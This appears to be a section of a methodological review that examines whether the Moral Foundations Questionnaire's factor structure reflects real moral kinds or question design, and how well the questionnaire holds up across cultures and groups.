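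In the last round, questions could load on any of the six factors. Atari and colleagues report that they discarded 14 of the 50 questions "for having cross-loadings", meaning links to more than one factor. Some clearly had them. A question saying that the well-off have a duty to help the less fortunate loaded 0.42 on care and 0.28 on equality, and one saying that children should learn to be loyal to their families loaded 0.42 on authority and 0.25 on loyalty. But at least four of the discarded questions had no substantial cross-loading. For example, "I admire people who strive to relieve human suffering" loaded 0.70 on care and less than 0.05 on everything else. They also wanted exactly six questions per foundation and little repetition, which probably explains why they dropped questions like this one.

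They also left in four questions, among the final 36, that have a higher loading on another foundation than on their own. The sports team question, written for loyalty, has a loading of 0.36 on authority and 0.10 on loyalty. The question about the body being a temple, written for purity, also has a higher loading on authority. They seem to have kept these questions for breadth, though removing them would have given a cleaner result. The third premise is therefore true of many questions but not all.

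### What the surviving questions ask

Atari and colleagues tried to keep each foundation broad. But the questions with the highest loadings cover a narrower subject than the foundation's name suggests, and each group no longer covers some topics that were in the question pool.

| Foundation | Questions with the highest loadings | In the pool but not in the MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion for people who suffer (0.73–0.74) | Not hurting people's feelings; the use of violence |
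| Equality | The same money or income for all (0.81–0.88) | Equal opportunities; treating one's children alike |
| Proportionality | More money and better living for hard workers (0.72) | Need; inheritance for children who help their parents |
| Loyalty | Loyalty to one's country (0.70–0.83) | Loyalty to family and friends |
| Authority | Respect for authority; obedience to parents (0.55–0.59) | Obeying one's boss; justified rebellion |
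| Purity | Chastity and virginity (0.79–0.84) | Disgusting acts; alcohol; touching a corpse |

The equality questions are a clear case. Four of the six mention money or income, and the three with the highest loadings are nearly the same in meaning: that it would be ideal if everyone ended up with roughly the same amount of money, that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount, and that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income. Someone who accepts one of these will nearly always accept the others. A fourth question, on whether people who work together should share the rewards equally, is about equality but not about income across society, and its loading is only 0.38.

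The definition of equality covers equal treatment as well as equal outcomes. A person could insist that courts, schools and parents treat everyone alike and still oppose equal incomes. The MFQ-2 would give this person a low score on equality. An AI system that used the score to predict how they wanted a teacher to treat pupils would get it wrong.

Purity has a similar problem. The two questions with the highest loadings are about chastity as a virtue and admiration for people who remain virgins until marriage. The third, at 0.48, is about unease over an acquaintance's sexual fetish. Questions on natural medicine, foul language and the body as a temple all load below 0.30. The factor is largely about sexual conduct, so we might learn little from it about the family in the first section that avoids pork.

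This supports the premise that questions in a group resemble one another. Questions about one moral concern ought to be alike, so resemblance is not a flaw in itself. But answers on chastity and virginity may correlate because both express a concern for purity, or because the questions are nearly synonymous. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so we can't tell from the loadings which is right.

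Programs that estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning could help researchers test whether the structure was written into the questions. If the similarities between the 36 questions were enough to predict which ones group together, before anyone had answered them, the groups would not be a discovery about the respondents. A successful prediction would remove a piece of evidence for the theory but would not refute it, because sentences about purity should also be similar in meaning if purity is a real moral kind.

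### How well the six factors fit

Cutting the last round's 50 questions to 36 raised the six-factor model's CFI from 0.958 to 0.979, well above the usual standard of 0.95. But Atari and colleagues used the same 3,902 people to choose the 36 questions and to compute the second figure. Zakharin and Bates had set aside half of their sample to test the fit on different people.

Testing the questionnaire on new respondents would guard against chance patterns, which probably matter little with nearly 4,000 people, but it would not correct for how the questions were selected. If the questionnaire leaves out questions that load on more than one factor, the factors will look more distinct in every later sample than they would with those questions included.

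The model behind these two figures was also more flexible than an ordinary confirmatory model. It let every question load on all six factors instead of only its own. With 36 questions and six factors, this adds 150 free parameters, so the model can fit cross-loadings that would count as misfit in an ordinary one.

Atari and colleagues also fitted the ordinary model separately in each of the 19 countries. The CFI ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates and averaged 0.86. This is clearly better than most results for the MFQ, though no country reached 0.95. The RMSEA was between 0.06 and 0.07 in every country, which many researchers would accept.

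They then improved the model by letting some pairs of questions correlate more, or less, than their shared factor implied. Of the 100 changes the software suggested, they kept only the 21 that linked two questions from the same foundation. The average CFI rose to 0.89. The pairs include chastity with virginity, and equal money with equal income, as one would expect if similar wording itself affects the correlation. Nine of the 21 pairs are within loyalty, where the questions about country form a separate group. Links between questions from different foundations would have been evidence against the six-part division, but the rule excluded them.

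The main paper reports a CFI of 0.896 for a multigroup model, which fits the same arrangement of factors in all 19 countries at once. That seems a little high. When each country has its own estimates, the joint CFI should be a weighted average of the separate ones, and only two countries reached 0.90 without the extra links. The multigroup model may have included those links or used a different estimation method. In either case, 0.896 is a better guide than 0.979 to how well six separate groups of questions describe the answers.

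### Five factors without five kinds

The last premise says that design alone could produce the factors. A constructed example can show that this is possible.

Suppose that moral concerns have no kinds at all. They lie evenly around a circle, as hours do on a clock face, and each shades into the next. Two questions about the same point on the circle correlate at 0.6. The correlation falls steadily with distance and reaches 0.2 for questions on opposite sides. If d is the distance in degrees, then

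r = 0.6 − 0.4 × (d / 180)

The circle has no gaps or boundaries, and no point on it is special. Now a psychologist with a theory of five foundations picks five points, 72 degrees apart, and writes six questions for each. The correlation between any two of the 30 questions can take only three values.

| Position of the two questions | Distance | Correlation between questions | Correlation between factors |
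|---|---|---|---|
| Same point | 0° | 0.60 | – |
| Neighbouring points | 72° | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Points further apart | 144° | 0.28 | 0.47 |

A five-factor model can reproduce these correlations exactly if every question has a loading of 0.775, the square root of 0.6. Two questions on the same factor then have an implied correlation of 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.60. For questions on neighbouring factors, which correlate at 0.73, the implied correlation is 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.44. For questions on other pairs of factors, which correlate at 0.47, it is 0.60 × 0.47 = 0.28. Apart from sampling error, the CFI is 1 and the RMSEA is 0. A one-factor model fits the same answers poorly, with a CFI of about 0.66 and an RMSEA of about 0.13.

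The psychologist's five-factor model fits perfectly and easily beats its rival, and its factors correspond to the theory. But the number of factors reflects only the number of points the psychologist chose. A colleague who believed in three foundations could pick three equally spaced points and find that three factors fit perfectly, and another could do the same with seven.

Suppose next that someone writes a question halfway between two of the five points. It correlates at 0.52 with the six questions on each side. It fits neither group, so a researcher refining the questionnaire would discard it for its cross-loadings. The question about the duties of the well-off, which fell between care and equality, was dropped from the MFQ-2 for this reason. The decision makes sense, because a scale is easier to interpret when each question measures one thing. But after enough such decisions, the lack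 of questions between the groups is no longer evidence of a gap in people's moral concerns.

If the researcher spread 30 questions evenly around the circle, 12 degrees apart, and divided them into five blocks of six, the first and last questions of a block would correlate at 0.47, while the last question of one block and the first of the next would correlate at 0.57. Wherever the researcher drew the boundaries, the data would show some questions correlating more strongly with a neighbour in another block than with some members of their own.

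The example shows that a model can fit well even if morality has no kinds, so a good fit alone can't rule out such a morality. It doesn't show that morality is a circle. The example is also much neater than real data, because six real questions never fall on exactly the same point, and their scatter causes misfit. The MFQ's poor fit therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that its structure was written into the questions. A questionnaire can have designed-in structure and still fit badly if its questions were meant to fall on five points but many of them fell elsewhere.

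### Questions that mean nothing

In 2017 Andrew Maul tested how easy it is to get good statistics from a questionnaire that measures nothing. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias, 2020) describes his three studies. In the first, 400 people answered a questionnaire on whether intelligence can change, with the word "intelligence" replaced by the invented word "gavagai". One item was that they could always substantially change how gavagai they were. Two correlated factors accounted for 99% of the answers' shared variance. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the questions of a scale, was 0.91, where 0.70 is a common minimum. The scores even correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original questions about intelligence.

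People may have understood the rest of the sentence, so Maul replaced whole questions with the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page. Finally, Maul removed the text altogether, leaving only a number and a row of answer options. Consistency was 0.96 both times. A single factor accounted for 92% of the shared variance with the mock Latin and 98% with the blanks. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from surveys by default and should not count them as evidence that a scale measures something.

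Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, think this goes too far. Respondents may have given "gavagai" a private meaning, such as a trait of their own choice, and then answered consistently. Interchangeable questions always look good in a factor analysis, whatever people take them to mean, and Maul's were almost completely interchangeable. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called this kind of scale a "bloated specific", meaning one narrow question asked many times over. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have found it far more damning if questions picked at random from different scales had given equally good results. They doubt this would happen, since researchers usually have to test, reword and cut their questions before a scale gives good results.

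Arias tested part of this. Of 610 people who answered the gavagai questions, 81.3% said that they had given the word a meaning, and their answers had a very different factor structure from those of the other 18.7%. A second study used seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", with 548 people. A factor model fitted their answers almost perfectly. But in a further analysis, the respondents fell into three types rather than having more or less of some underlying quantity: some stuck to the middle of the scale, some tended to disagree with everything, and some answered more or less at random.

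The same thing happened when Arias simulated 200 respondents of four distinct types answering ten questions. A one-factor model fitted the data with a CFI of 1.000 under one estimation method and 0.970 under another, while a model that grouped respondents by type classified 98% of them correctly. So a one-factor model can fit well even when people differ by type rather than by degree.

Only part of this carries over directly to the MFQ-2. Its questions are meaningful, and the researchers removed people who failed attention checks. Habits such as always choosing the middle option push all answers in the same direction, which would tend to produce one broad factor rather than six separate ones. The 19-country study presented the questions in random order, so neighbouring positions can't explain the groups either. The lesson about interchangeable questions applies more directly. Three questions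 about equal incomes are highly consistent with each other, as Cattell's phrase would lead one to expect.

A habit of agreeing may still distort how the foundations relate to one another. The question pool for the MFQ-2 contained a few reversed questions, which the MFQ lacks. In the US, people who scored high on authority in the MFQ tended to reject the statement that it is sometimes justified to rebel against authorities. The correlation was −0.50, compared with 0.03 in India. Agreement that nothing is sacred about the human body had a correlation with MFQ purity scores of −0.29 in the US and 0.06 in India. Indian respondents may see less conflict between these views, but a tendency to agree with any statement would have the same effect. The first round eliminated all the reversed questions, so the MFQ-2 has the same weakness as the MFQ.

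A habit of agreeing with survey questions could affect the evidence for splitting fairness into two foundations. Atari and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between equality and proportionality across the 19 countries, and took the low figure as evidence that they are distinct. But agreeing with the equality questions means endorsing the same income for everyone, while agreeing with the proportionality questions means endorsing more money for hard workers. People who firmly hold one of these views have a reason to reject the other, so we might expect a negative correlation. A habit of agreeing would raise it. Equality and proportionality could therefore be opposed answers to a single question about income that look nearly independent because of the habit. However, many people do want both less inequality and rewards for effort, as Atari and colleagues point out, and balanced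 questions would be needed to decide the matter.

### What a factor cannot establish

Even if the questions were flawless, a well-fitting factor model would not show why the answers correlate. In a factor model, they correlate because they have a common cause. A person's concern for purity, for example, shapes their answers on both chastity and foul language, and neither answer affects the other. In a network model, moral opinions support one another directly, without a common cause, so someone who comes to value chastity may start to dislike crude jokes.

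The two models can imply exactly the same correlations. For example, the six questions at one point of the circle all correlate at 0.6. A single factor with loadings of 0.775 would produce these correlations, and so would a network in which each pair of questions has a direct link of the right strength. Network researchers measure a link by the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two answers when the other four are held constant. Here it is 0.6 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 0.18, for all 15 pairs. No sample of answers, however large, could show which model was right. The same is true in general, because a network with enough links can reproduce any correlations that a factor model produces.

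To tell the factor and network models apart, researchers have to change one moral judgment and see whether related ones change too. If they persuaded people that chastity does not matter, without affecting a general concern for purity, the factor model predicts that the other purity answers would stay the same, while the network model predicts that they would shift. Atari and colleagues note that whether a change in one foundation would change another has gone largely unexamined.

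Factors are also limited because they summarize differences between people. Rhemtulla and colleagues point out that a dimension on which people differ need not be sensible or interesting. Such a dimension also need not describe how any one person's judgments vary from case to case.

A nurse deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake might give less weight to the hospital's rules the more she thinks about the colleague, and vice versa. Loyalty and authority would then conflict in her decisions at work, and her neighbours might show the same tension in their own jobs. Yet across the town, people who care more than average about loyalty may also care more than average about authority, perhaps because both attitudes come with a traditional upbringing. A survey of the town would then find a positive correlation, and a factor analysis might merge the two into one factor. That correlation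 would describe differences between people, so it could be correct even if loyalty and authority conflict within each person's decisions.

An AI system that serves the nurse needs to know about her decisions. If it relied on the town's correlation, it would take her loyalty to the colleague as a sign that she wanted the rules enforced. To learn how one person's concerns are organized, researchers would need many judgments from that person in situations where those concerns conflict.

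### What defenders can reply

Many questions designed to measure a foundation failed to do so. If writing questions for five foundations guaranteed five factors, the MFQ would not have fitted so badly for so long. The MFQ-2 started with 116 questions because its authors expected to discard most of them. People's answers therefore limit which foundations an author can build into a questionnaire. Even on the circle, a "foundation" made of questions from six scattered points would not form a factor.

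This reply refutes the crudest version of the charge, that respondents merely reproduce the researchers' categories. It shows that people's answers to questions within a group are more alike than their answers to questions from different groups, but not that there are natural boundaries between the groups. The failures are also informative about the theory only if researchers count them as evidence against it. When answers about family loyalty grouped with answers about authority, the researchers changed the questions and kept the foundations.

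Defenders can also point to predictions about things outside the questionnaire. Atari and colleagues registered 18 predictions in advance, three for each foundation, and gave the MFQ-2 to 1,410 new people along with other scales. Seventeen predictions held. For example, care scores correlated with empathic concern (0.63), equality with support for redistribution (0.56), and purity with religiosity (0.72). The one that failed was that people with higher authority scores would score lower on left-wing authoritarianism; the two were unrelated. Across 30 outcomes, the MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variance on average, compared with 30% for the MFQ, and it still did clearly better when the researchers left proportionality out.

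The correlations between the foundation scores and the 18 outcomes are respectable evidence that the scores measure something, but weaker evidence that they measure six separate things. If the foundations are distinct, each outcome should correlate most strongly with the foundation it was meant to match. Only eight of the 18 did. Nine correlated most strongly with another foundation, and one was a tie. For example, the researchers expected people with high proportionality scores to believe that the world is just, and the correlation was 0.29, but loyalty, authority and purity each correlated with that belief above 0.50. Controlling for the other foundations helps a little. In the regressions in Atari and colleagues' supplement, the intended foundation is the strongest predictor for ten of the 18 outcomes.

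The other scales were also questionnaires. The redistribution scale covers taxes and help for the poor, and the equality questions cover money and income, so some of the correlation may again come from similar content. Rhemtulla and colleagues conclude from Maul's studies that researchers should look at behaviour as well as self-reports.

A different reply is that the theory never rested on factor analysis. Its five criteria for a foundation draw on other kinds of evidence, and Atari and colleagues argue that equality and proportionality each meet them. They cite studies in which people react quickly to violations of both, and others that find both concerns in young children and, to some extent, in other primates. If this evidence is sound, it supports the claim that humans have these concerns, whatever the faults of the questionnaires. But evidence that children object to unequal shares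 does not show that adults' views on income, school admissions and court sentences belong to a single foundation. Supporters still rely heavily on the questionnaires for claims about where one foundation ends and another begins.

Finally, every scale begins with a theory, and a test of arithmetic is no worse because its authors had arithmetic in mind. Rhemtulla and colleagues say that standard methods assume a scale's questions at least partly measure what they were written to measure. The methods are not designed to detect when the questions fail to do so. Researchers who want to measure how much people care about equal incomes or patriotism can accept that assumption and use the MFQ-2 with some confidence.

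The assumption is harder to accept when researchers conclude that morality itself divides into six kinds, because that division is part of what they assumed. To test it, they would need questions that nobody had sorted in advance, including some that may not fit neatly into one group, such as questions about need, family loyalty and the duties of the rich. If the answers still fell into the same six groups, with few questions in between, there would be much less reason to think the structure had been written into the questions.

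## Whether the same structure appears across cultures and groups

If people everywhere share the foundations, the same questions should form the same groups wherever researchers ask them. The large 2011 study of the MFQ could hardly test this, because almost 95% of its respondents lived in Western democracies. Researchers have since used the questionnaires in dozens of other countries and often failed to find the expected groups, but it is hard to tell whether the theory or the questionnaire is at fault.

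### When equal scores mean different things

Before comparing two groups of people, researchers have to check that the questions work in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. In a factor model, a person's answer to a question is on average

expected answer = intercept + loading × concern

Concern is a person's position on the factor. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose concern is zero, and zero means the same level of concern in every group.

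For one authority item in the MFQ, people rate how far they agree that, as soldiers, they would obey an order they disagreed with. People in a country that makes all young adults serve in the army might agree more readily than people in a country that doesn't, whatever they think of parents, teachers or judges, because they have had years of reminders that soldiers obey. On the MFQ's scale from 0 to 5, the numbers might be as follows.

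| Country | Intercept | Loading | Average answer | Average concern for authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 1 |
| With conscription | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0 |

People in the country without conscription care more about authority, but the average answers are equal, so a researcher who compared only the answers would miss this difference.

Invariance comes in levels, and each level also requires the ones above it in this table.

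| Level | What must be the same in all groups | What researchers can then compare | How the soldier question could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | How people group the questions | In one country it goes with questions about patriotism |
| Metric | Loadings | Correlations, such as the link between authority and voting | After a coup, people who respect authority disagree about whether the army deserves it |
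| Scalar | Intercepts | Average scores | Conscription makes everyone agree more |

To test these levels, researchers fit one model to all the groups at once and require more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups. Metric invariance fails if the fit gets much worse when they make the loadings equal. A common threshold is a drop in CFI of more than 0.01.

The test can detect the odd result on the soldier question only because the other authority questions don't show the same jump. If people in one country agreed more readily with every authority question, by similar amounts, the model would treat the whole difference as stronger concern for authority. Reverse-worded questions would help to catch this, but neither the MFQ nor the MFQ-2 has any.

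### Two large studies that disagree

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) analysed answers to the short, 20-item MFQ from an online survey of 8,055 students in 27 countries. They divided the countries into three sets of nine, each covering most regions of the world, so they could revise the model on one set and test it on the next.

The standard five-factor model failed in all nine countries of the first set. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least one pair of factors exceeded 1, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the answers can support. The nine countries included the United States and Germany, so the failure was not simply due to applying a Western model outside the West.

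Iurino and Saucier then pooled the first set and rotated the factors to bring them as close as possible to the 2011 pattern. Even so, only 10 of the 20 questions loaded most strongly on the intended factor. Their revised model, based on this result, ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but only two of the nine in the third. In the six countries, the CFI was 0.870 when only the grouping of questions had to match across countries. It fell to 0.819 with equal loadings and to 0.621 with equal intercepts. Atari and colleagues concluded that the short MFQ cannot support meaningful comparisons between countries.

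Careless students don't fully explain the failures, because other questionnaires did better with the same respondents. The model for a survey of general beliefs about how the world works failed in only two countries. Researchers from several countries had developed that survey together, whereas the MFQ was written in the West and translated by others. Iurino and Saucier also mention other possible explanations, including the small samples, the fixed order of the questions and the use of the MFQ's short form.

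The short form may be the most important of these, because the MFQ has two question formats, relevance and judgement. Suppose that any two moral questions correlate at 0.10, that sharing a foundation adds 0.05, and that sharing a format adds 0.30. In the short MFQ, each foundation has two questions in each format. Two of the six pairs within a foundation share a format, so the average correlation within a foundation is 0.15 + 0.30 × 2/6 = 0.25. Between two foundations, 8 of the 16 pairs share a format, so the average is 0.10 + 0.30 × 8/16 = 0.25. If all loadings are equal, the model's estimate of the correlation between two factors is the average between foundations divided by the average within them, which here is exactly 1.

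| Version | Average correlation within a foundation | Average correlation between foundations | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, both formats | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 30 questions, both formats | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 15 relevance questions only | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

If the format effect were slightly stronger, the correlation in the short MFQ would exceed 1 and the model would fail, even though the foundations do affect people's answers in this example. If the same people answered only the relevance questions, a five-factor model would fit their answers perfectly.

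This may largely explain why Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested a short form in 30 societies and found five factors in both Western and non-Western samples. They seem to have used only the 15 relevance questions, and the five-factor model fits those much better than it fits the full MFQ.

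Iurino and Saucier fitted the model separately in each country, with between 139 and 411 students per country, whereas Doğruyol and colleagues pooled countries into a Western and a non-Western group and compared the two. Pooling makes the estimates more stable but can hide differences between countries. If family loyalty correlated with authority in one non-Western country and with patriotism in another, the pooled sample would show a blend that fits neither country.

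The disagreement is also smaller than the title of the 2019 paper implies. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the questions grouped in the same way in the Western and non-Western samples, which is the weakest level of invariance, but that the loadings differed. *moral foundations objections*, a page of lecture notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, therefore lists their study as a failure of metric invariance.

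### Black and White Americans

The psychologists Don Davis and Kenneth Rice noticed that Black Americans are on average both more religious and more liberal than White Americans. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which links the binding foundations to both religion and conservatism. Nearly nine in ten participants in the research behind the MFQ were White. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that Davis, Rice and their colleagues therefore gave the MFQ to 1,183 Black and White students in two studies.

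The loadings were similar for Black and White students but the intercepts were not, so differences in the groups' average scores may come from the questions. As quoted in *moral foundations objections*, Davis and colleagues warn researchers to consider whether the scale works similarly across groups before comparing means. The questions were in English for everyone, so translation cannot be the cause, but some questions may still call different things to mind. For example, a question about respect for authority could make one student think of grandparents and another of the police.

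Equal loadings are enough for comparing correlations between groups. Conservatism was more weakly correlated with authority and purity among Black students than among White students. Purity scores would therefore predict politics less accurately for Black students. Davis and colleagues suggest that liberals and conservatives may rank the binding virtues differently, and that saying liberals rely on them less may be an overstatement.

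This finding suggests that the familiar political pattern depends partly on which moral and political views go together in a community, so that pattern is weak evidence for universal mechanisms. The finding does not show that Black Americans have different foundations.

### Iran and Pakistan

In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) used the MFQ and also looked for values it might have missed, across six studies with 1,945 participants. When they gave Iranians a new Persian translation of the MFQ, exploratory factor analysis produced five factors, but these were hard to interpret and did not match the five foundations. Neither the original structure nor the new one fit well. Iranians and Americans also used the questions differently, so their raw scores were not comparable.

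The researchers then interviewed Iranians about their moral values and built a model from the answers. One prominent value was qeirat, which involves guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. The researchers developed this into a set of values, studied how it related to other traits and attitudes, and proposed it as an additional foundation in Iran.

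Qeirat spans several of the theory's categories. Defending the country looks like loyalty, protecting relatives could be care, and guarding women may have to do with purity. If Iranians treat all this as one concern, they divide moral concerns differently from the theory. A defender of the theory could answer that qeirat is a virtue that Iranian culture has built from several universal foundations, or accept it as a new foundation. The interviews are valuable either way, because no analysis of the MFQ could have revealed a value that none of its questions covered. The MFQ-2 would also be a poor tool for finding qeirat, since it no longer includes the questions on family loyalty.

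Results also vary within Iran. In *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023) review an earlier Iranian study that used three datasets. Exploratory analysis found two factors in two of the datasets and three in the other. If the number of factors varies within one country, researchers should be cautious about attributing a difference between countries to culture.

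Akhtar and colleagues gave the 30-item MFQ to 370 people aged 18 to 26 who had always lived in Punjab, Pakistan. The answers fell into two main groups, one for each question format. The first contained 12 relevance questions, and the second contained judgements from all five foundations. One judgement was tied between the two, and the three other relevance questions formed a small third group. The researchers made a 12-question scale from each main group. Both scales were highly consistent, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.88, but the correlation between them was only 0.29. People who felt close to their religion scored higher on the judgement scale (0.23) but not on the relevance scale (0.03).

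Akhtar and colleagues suggest that Muslim beliefs may discourage people from denying good qualities in themselves, and that this affects the judgements more because they are more personal. But most of the judgements are about society or other people, such as the one that justice is the most important requirement for a society. Format also had a large effect in Britain, so the split in Pakistan may have little to do with Islam.

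The formats could also have masked the foundations. Akhtar and colleagues describe some of their analyses as confirmatory, but they extracted a fixed number of components and did not test a five-factor model. To find out whether the foundations explained anything beyond the formats, they would have needed a model with factors for both.

### The MFQ-2 in 19 countries

The MFQ-2 avoids this problem by using a single question format. Atari and colleagues tested its invariance with the same 3,902 people in 19 countries whose answers they had used to choose the final questions. They used a newer method called alignment, because section by section comparisons of exact equality would almost certainly have failed with so many groups. A single odd question in one country can spoil the fit.

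Alignment starts with a model in which the same questions belong to each factor in every country, but each country has its own loadings and intercepts. The software then adjusts the average and spread of each factor in each country so that most loadings and intercepts nearly agree across countries and only a few differ greatly. Suppose people in one country score half a point higher than others on five purity questions and two points higher on the sixth. Alignment would attribute half a point to stronger concern for purity and the remaining point and a half to a peculiarity of the sixth question. This is sensible if most questions work the same way across countries. If five of the six questions shared a bias and only one was sound, alignment would wrongly count the bias as concern for purity.

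Atari and colleagues adopted a rule of thumb that allows up to 25% of the loadings or intercepts to differ between countries. Each foundation has six questions, asked in 19 countries, which gives 114 loadings and 114 intercepts. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Foundation | Loadings that differ | Intercepts that differ | Number of intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% | 6 |
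| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% | 13 |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% | 19 |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% | 25 |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% | 28 |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% | 45 |

The MFQ-2 clearly did well on loadings. They suggest that each question is linked to its foundation about equally strongly in all 19 countries, although with only about 205 people per country, the method may have missed moderate differences. The intercepts are less reassuring. Loyalty passed the 25% rule, but it would have failed, at 25.4%, if one more intercept had differed. This rule alone is not a good enough reason to treat comparisons of loyalty as safe and comparisons of purity as unsafe.

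Purity clearly failed the test for comparability across countries, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing its averages. They trace the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but these two countries account for only 10 of the 45 intercepts that differed. The question about treating the body as a temple varied most, with 10 differing intercepts, but more than a third of the intercepts for the other five questions also differed. The same average purity score in Egypt and Argentina may therefore reflect quite different levels of concern.

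*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) describes a dispute over how much this matters. Some methodologists require scalar invariance before any comparison of averages, while other researchers think weaker levels of invariance are enough for many psychological questions. The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Testing whether purity correlates with religiosity in each country does not require scalar invariance, but ranking countries by purity or pooling their scores does.

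Even when the questions group the same way across countries, the foundations can relate to one another differently. Equality and proportionality correlated at 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates and at −0.04 in Belgium. Atari and colleagues suggest that these two foundations are more independent in countries culturally closer to the United States, but the correlation behind this suggestion is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, which is too uncertain to establish a trend.

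### Future teachers in Ghana

Wild and colleagues reanalysed answers to the English MFQ-2 from 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. The six-factor model fit very well, with a CFI of 0.980 and an RMSEA of 0.043. But a single-factor model also met the usual standard for CFI, at 0.956, and its RMSEA of 0.062 was just over the limit. Their method treats answers as ordered categories and often gives higher CFIs than the methods behind most of the earlier figures, so the 0.980 does not mean that the MFQ-2 works better in Ghana than elsewhere.

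The theory's broad division between individualizing and binding foundations almost disappeared, since the two broad factors correlated at 0.97. Care, loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (which Wild and colleagues count as a binding foundation) each loaded above 0.90 on their broad factor, while equality loaded at only 0.41. So the trainees differed mainly in how strongly they endorsed nearly all the foundations, and to some extent in whether they wanted equal outcomes.

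That could reflect how people in Ghana think about morality. Wild and colleagues point out that the ethics of the Akan, the country's largest ethnic group, stress duties to the community and respect for elders along with care for others, so people may see little contrast between protecting individuals and supporting the group. The trainees may also have agreed with most statements out of politeness or habit. Their average scores for loyalty and authority were 4.3 out of 5, which left little room for differences. Answers to the purity questions were also not very consistent with one another (alpha = 0.58).

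Wild and colleagues tested invariance only between men and women, and found it even at the strictest level. This makes comparisons of men and women within the sample more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether the questions work the same way in Ghana and Switzerland. Other tests of the MFQ-2 have also had mixed results. According to Wild and colleagues' review, a Turkish study supported six factors, while a study in Britain and the United States supported them only after splitting loyalty into loyalty to the nation and loyalty to other groups.

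### Bad questions, bad translations or different moralities

A study may fail to find the expected structure because the questions are bad, the translation is bad, or the people surveyed don't share the structure. Much of the evidence against the original MFQ suggests that the questions are at fault. The short form failed in the United States and Germany as well as in Kenya and India, and the question formats distorted the results in Britain as well as in Pakistan. Because the questionnaire performs badly even in the country where it was developed, it tells us little about cultural differences.

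Translation probably causes some of the trouble, especially where one question has an unusual intercept in one country. It can't be the main cause, because people in the United States, Kenya and India all answered the short MFQ in English. Black and White American students did too, and their intercepts still differed. Researchers could test a translation by giving both versions to bilingual people. If they agreed more with a statement in Spanish than in English, the wording would be the likely reason.

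To show that people lack a common structure, researchers must use questions that work well in each place separately but still group differently from place to place. The purity intercepts of the MFQ-2 measure how readily people agree with a statement, not which statements go together, so they are not evidence of this kind. Qeirat comes closer, since it emerged from what Iranians said about their own values. To make a strong case, researchers would need to develop questions locally in several countries, cover the same range of topics in each, and find that the questions group differently in ways that hold up in new samples.

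Even if the same groups did appear everywhere, this would not show that the shared structure in people's answers is innate. Shared religious teaching, for example, could also produce it. Christians were the largest religious group in 13 of the 19 MFQ-2 samples, and Muslims in four. Both religions teach chastity, so believers in Peru and Morocco might give similar patterns of answers about virginity because they learned related doctrines.

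## What appears when researchers do not start from the foundations

Interviewers in Iran found qeirat because they let people name their own values. Other researchers have also tried to study morality without giving people a preset list of concerns. They have asked people to predict wrongdoing, collected reports of moral events by phone, read stories from an online forum and derived a rival list from game theory. All of them still used their own categories at some stage, and what they could find depended on when they introduced them.

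### Predicting one wrong from another

People who learn that robins have a certain chemical in their brains think sparrows are more likely to have it than geese. Psychologists use such guesses, called category-based induction, to work out which animals people group together. Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, applied the method to wrongdoing. Suppose a man pushes ahead of someone in a queue (fairness). If people group wrongs into individualizing and binding ones, they should think he is more likely to drive past an injured stranger (care) than to call his boss an idiot in an email (authority).

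Landy and Bartels chose seven wrongs for each of six foundations. The sixth was liberty, which covers bullying by politicians and overbearing parenting. They also included seven harmless acts and seven breaches of etiquette. In earlier tests, people had rated the wrongs for each foundation about equally bad, so severity should not affect the grouping. Then 372 Americans estimated how likely someone who had done one act was to do another. The table shows the average estimates, with both directions combined.

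| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Liberty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60% | 52% | 56% | 52% | 45% | 37% |
| Fairness | | 63% | 57% | 55% | 46% | 35% |
| Authority | | | 68% | 55% | 40% | 38% |
| Loyalty | | | | 61% | 39% | 35% |
| Liberty | | | | | 60% | 28% |
| Purity | | | | | | 36% |

A care violation made people expect an authority violation (56%) slightly more than a fairness violation (52%). Cluster analysis, which merges the most similar categories step by step, grouped care, fairness, authority, loyalty and etiquette. Landy and Bartels call this group propriety and treat purity and liberty as separate groups. The analysis did not produce the division into individualizing and binding foundations.

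Purity and liberty are distinct from the other foundations for different reasons. People thought that someone who had violated another person's liberty was 60% likely to do so again, and less likely to commit other kinds of wrong. But they thought that someone who had committed a purity violation was no more likely to commit another than to commit an authority violation. They may have thought the purity violations improbable for anyone, since many were unusual.

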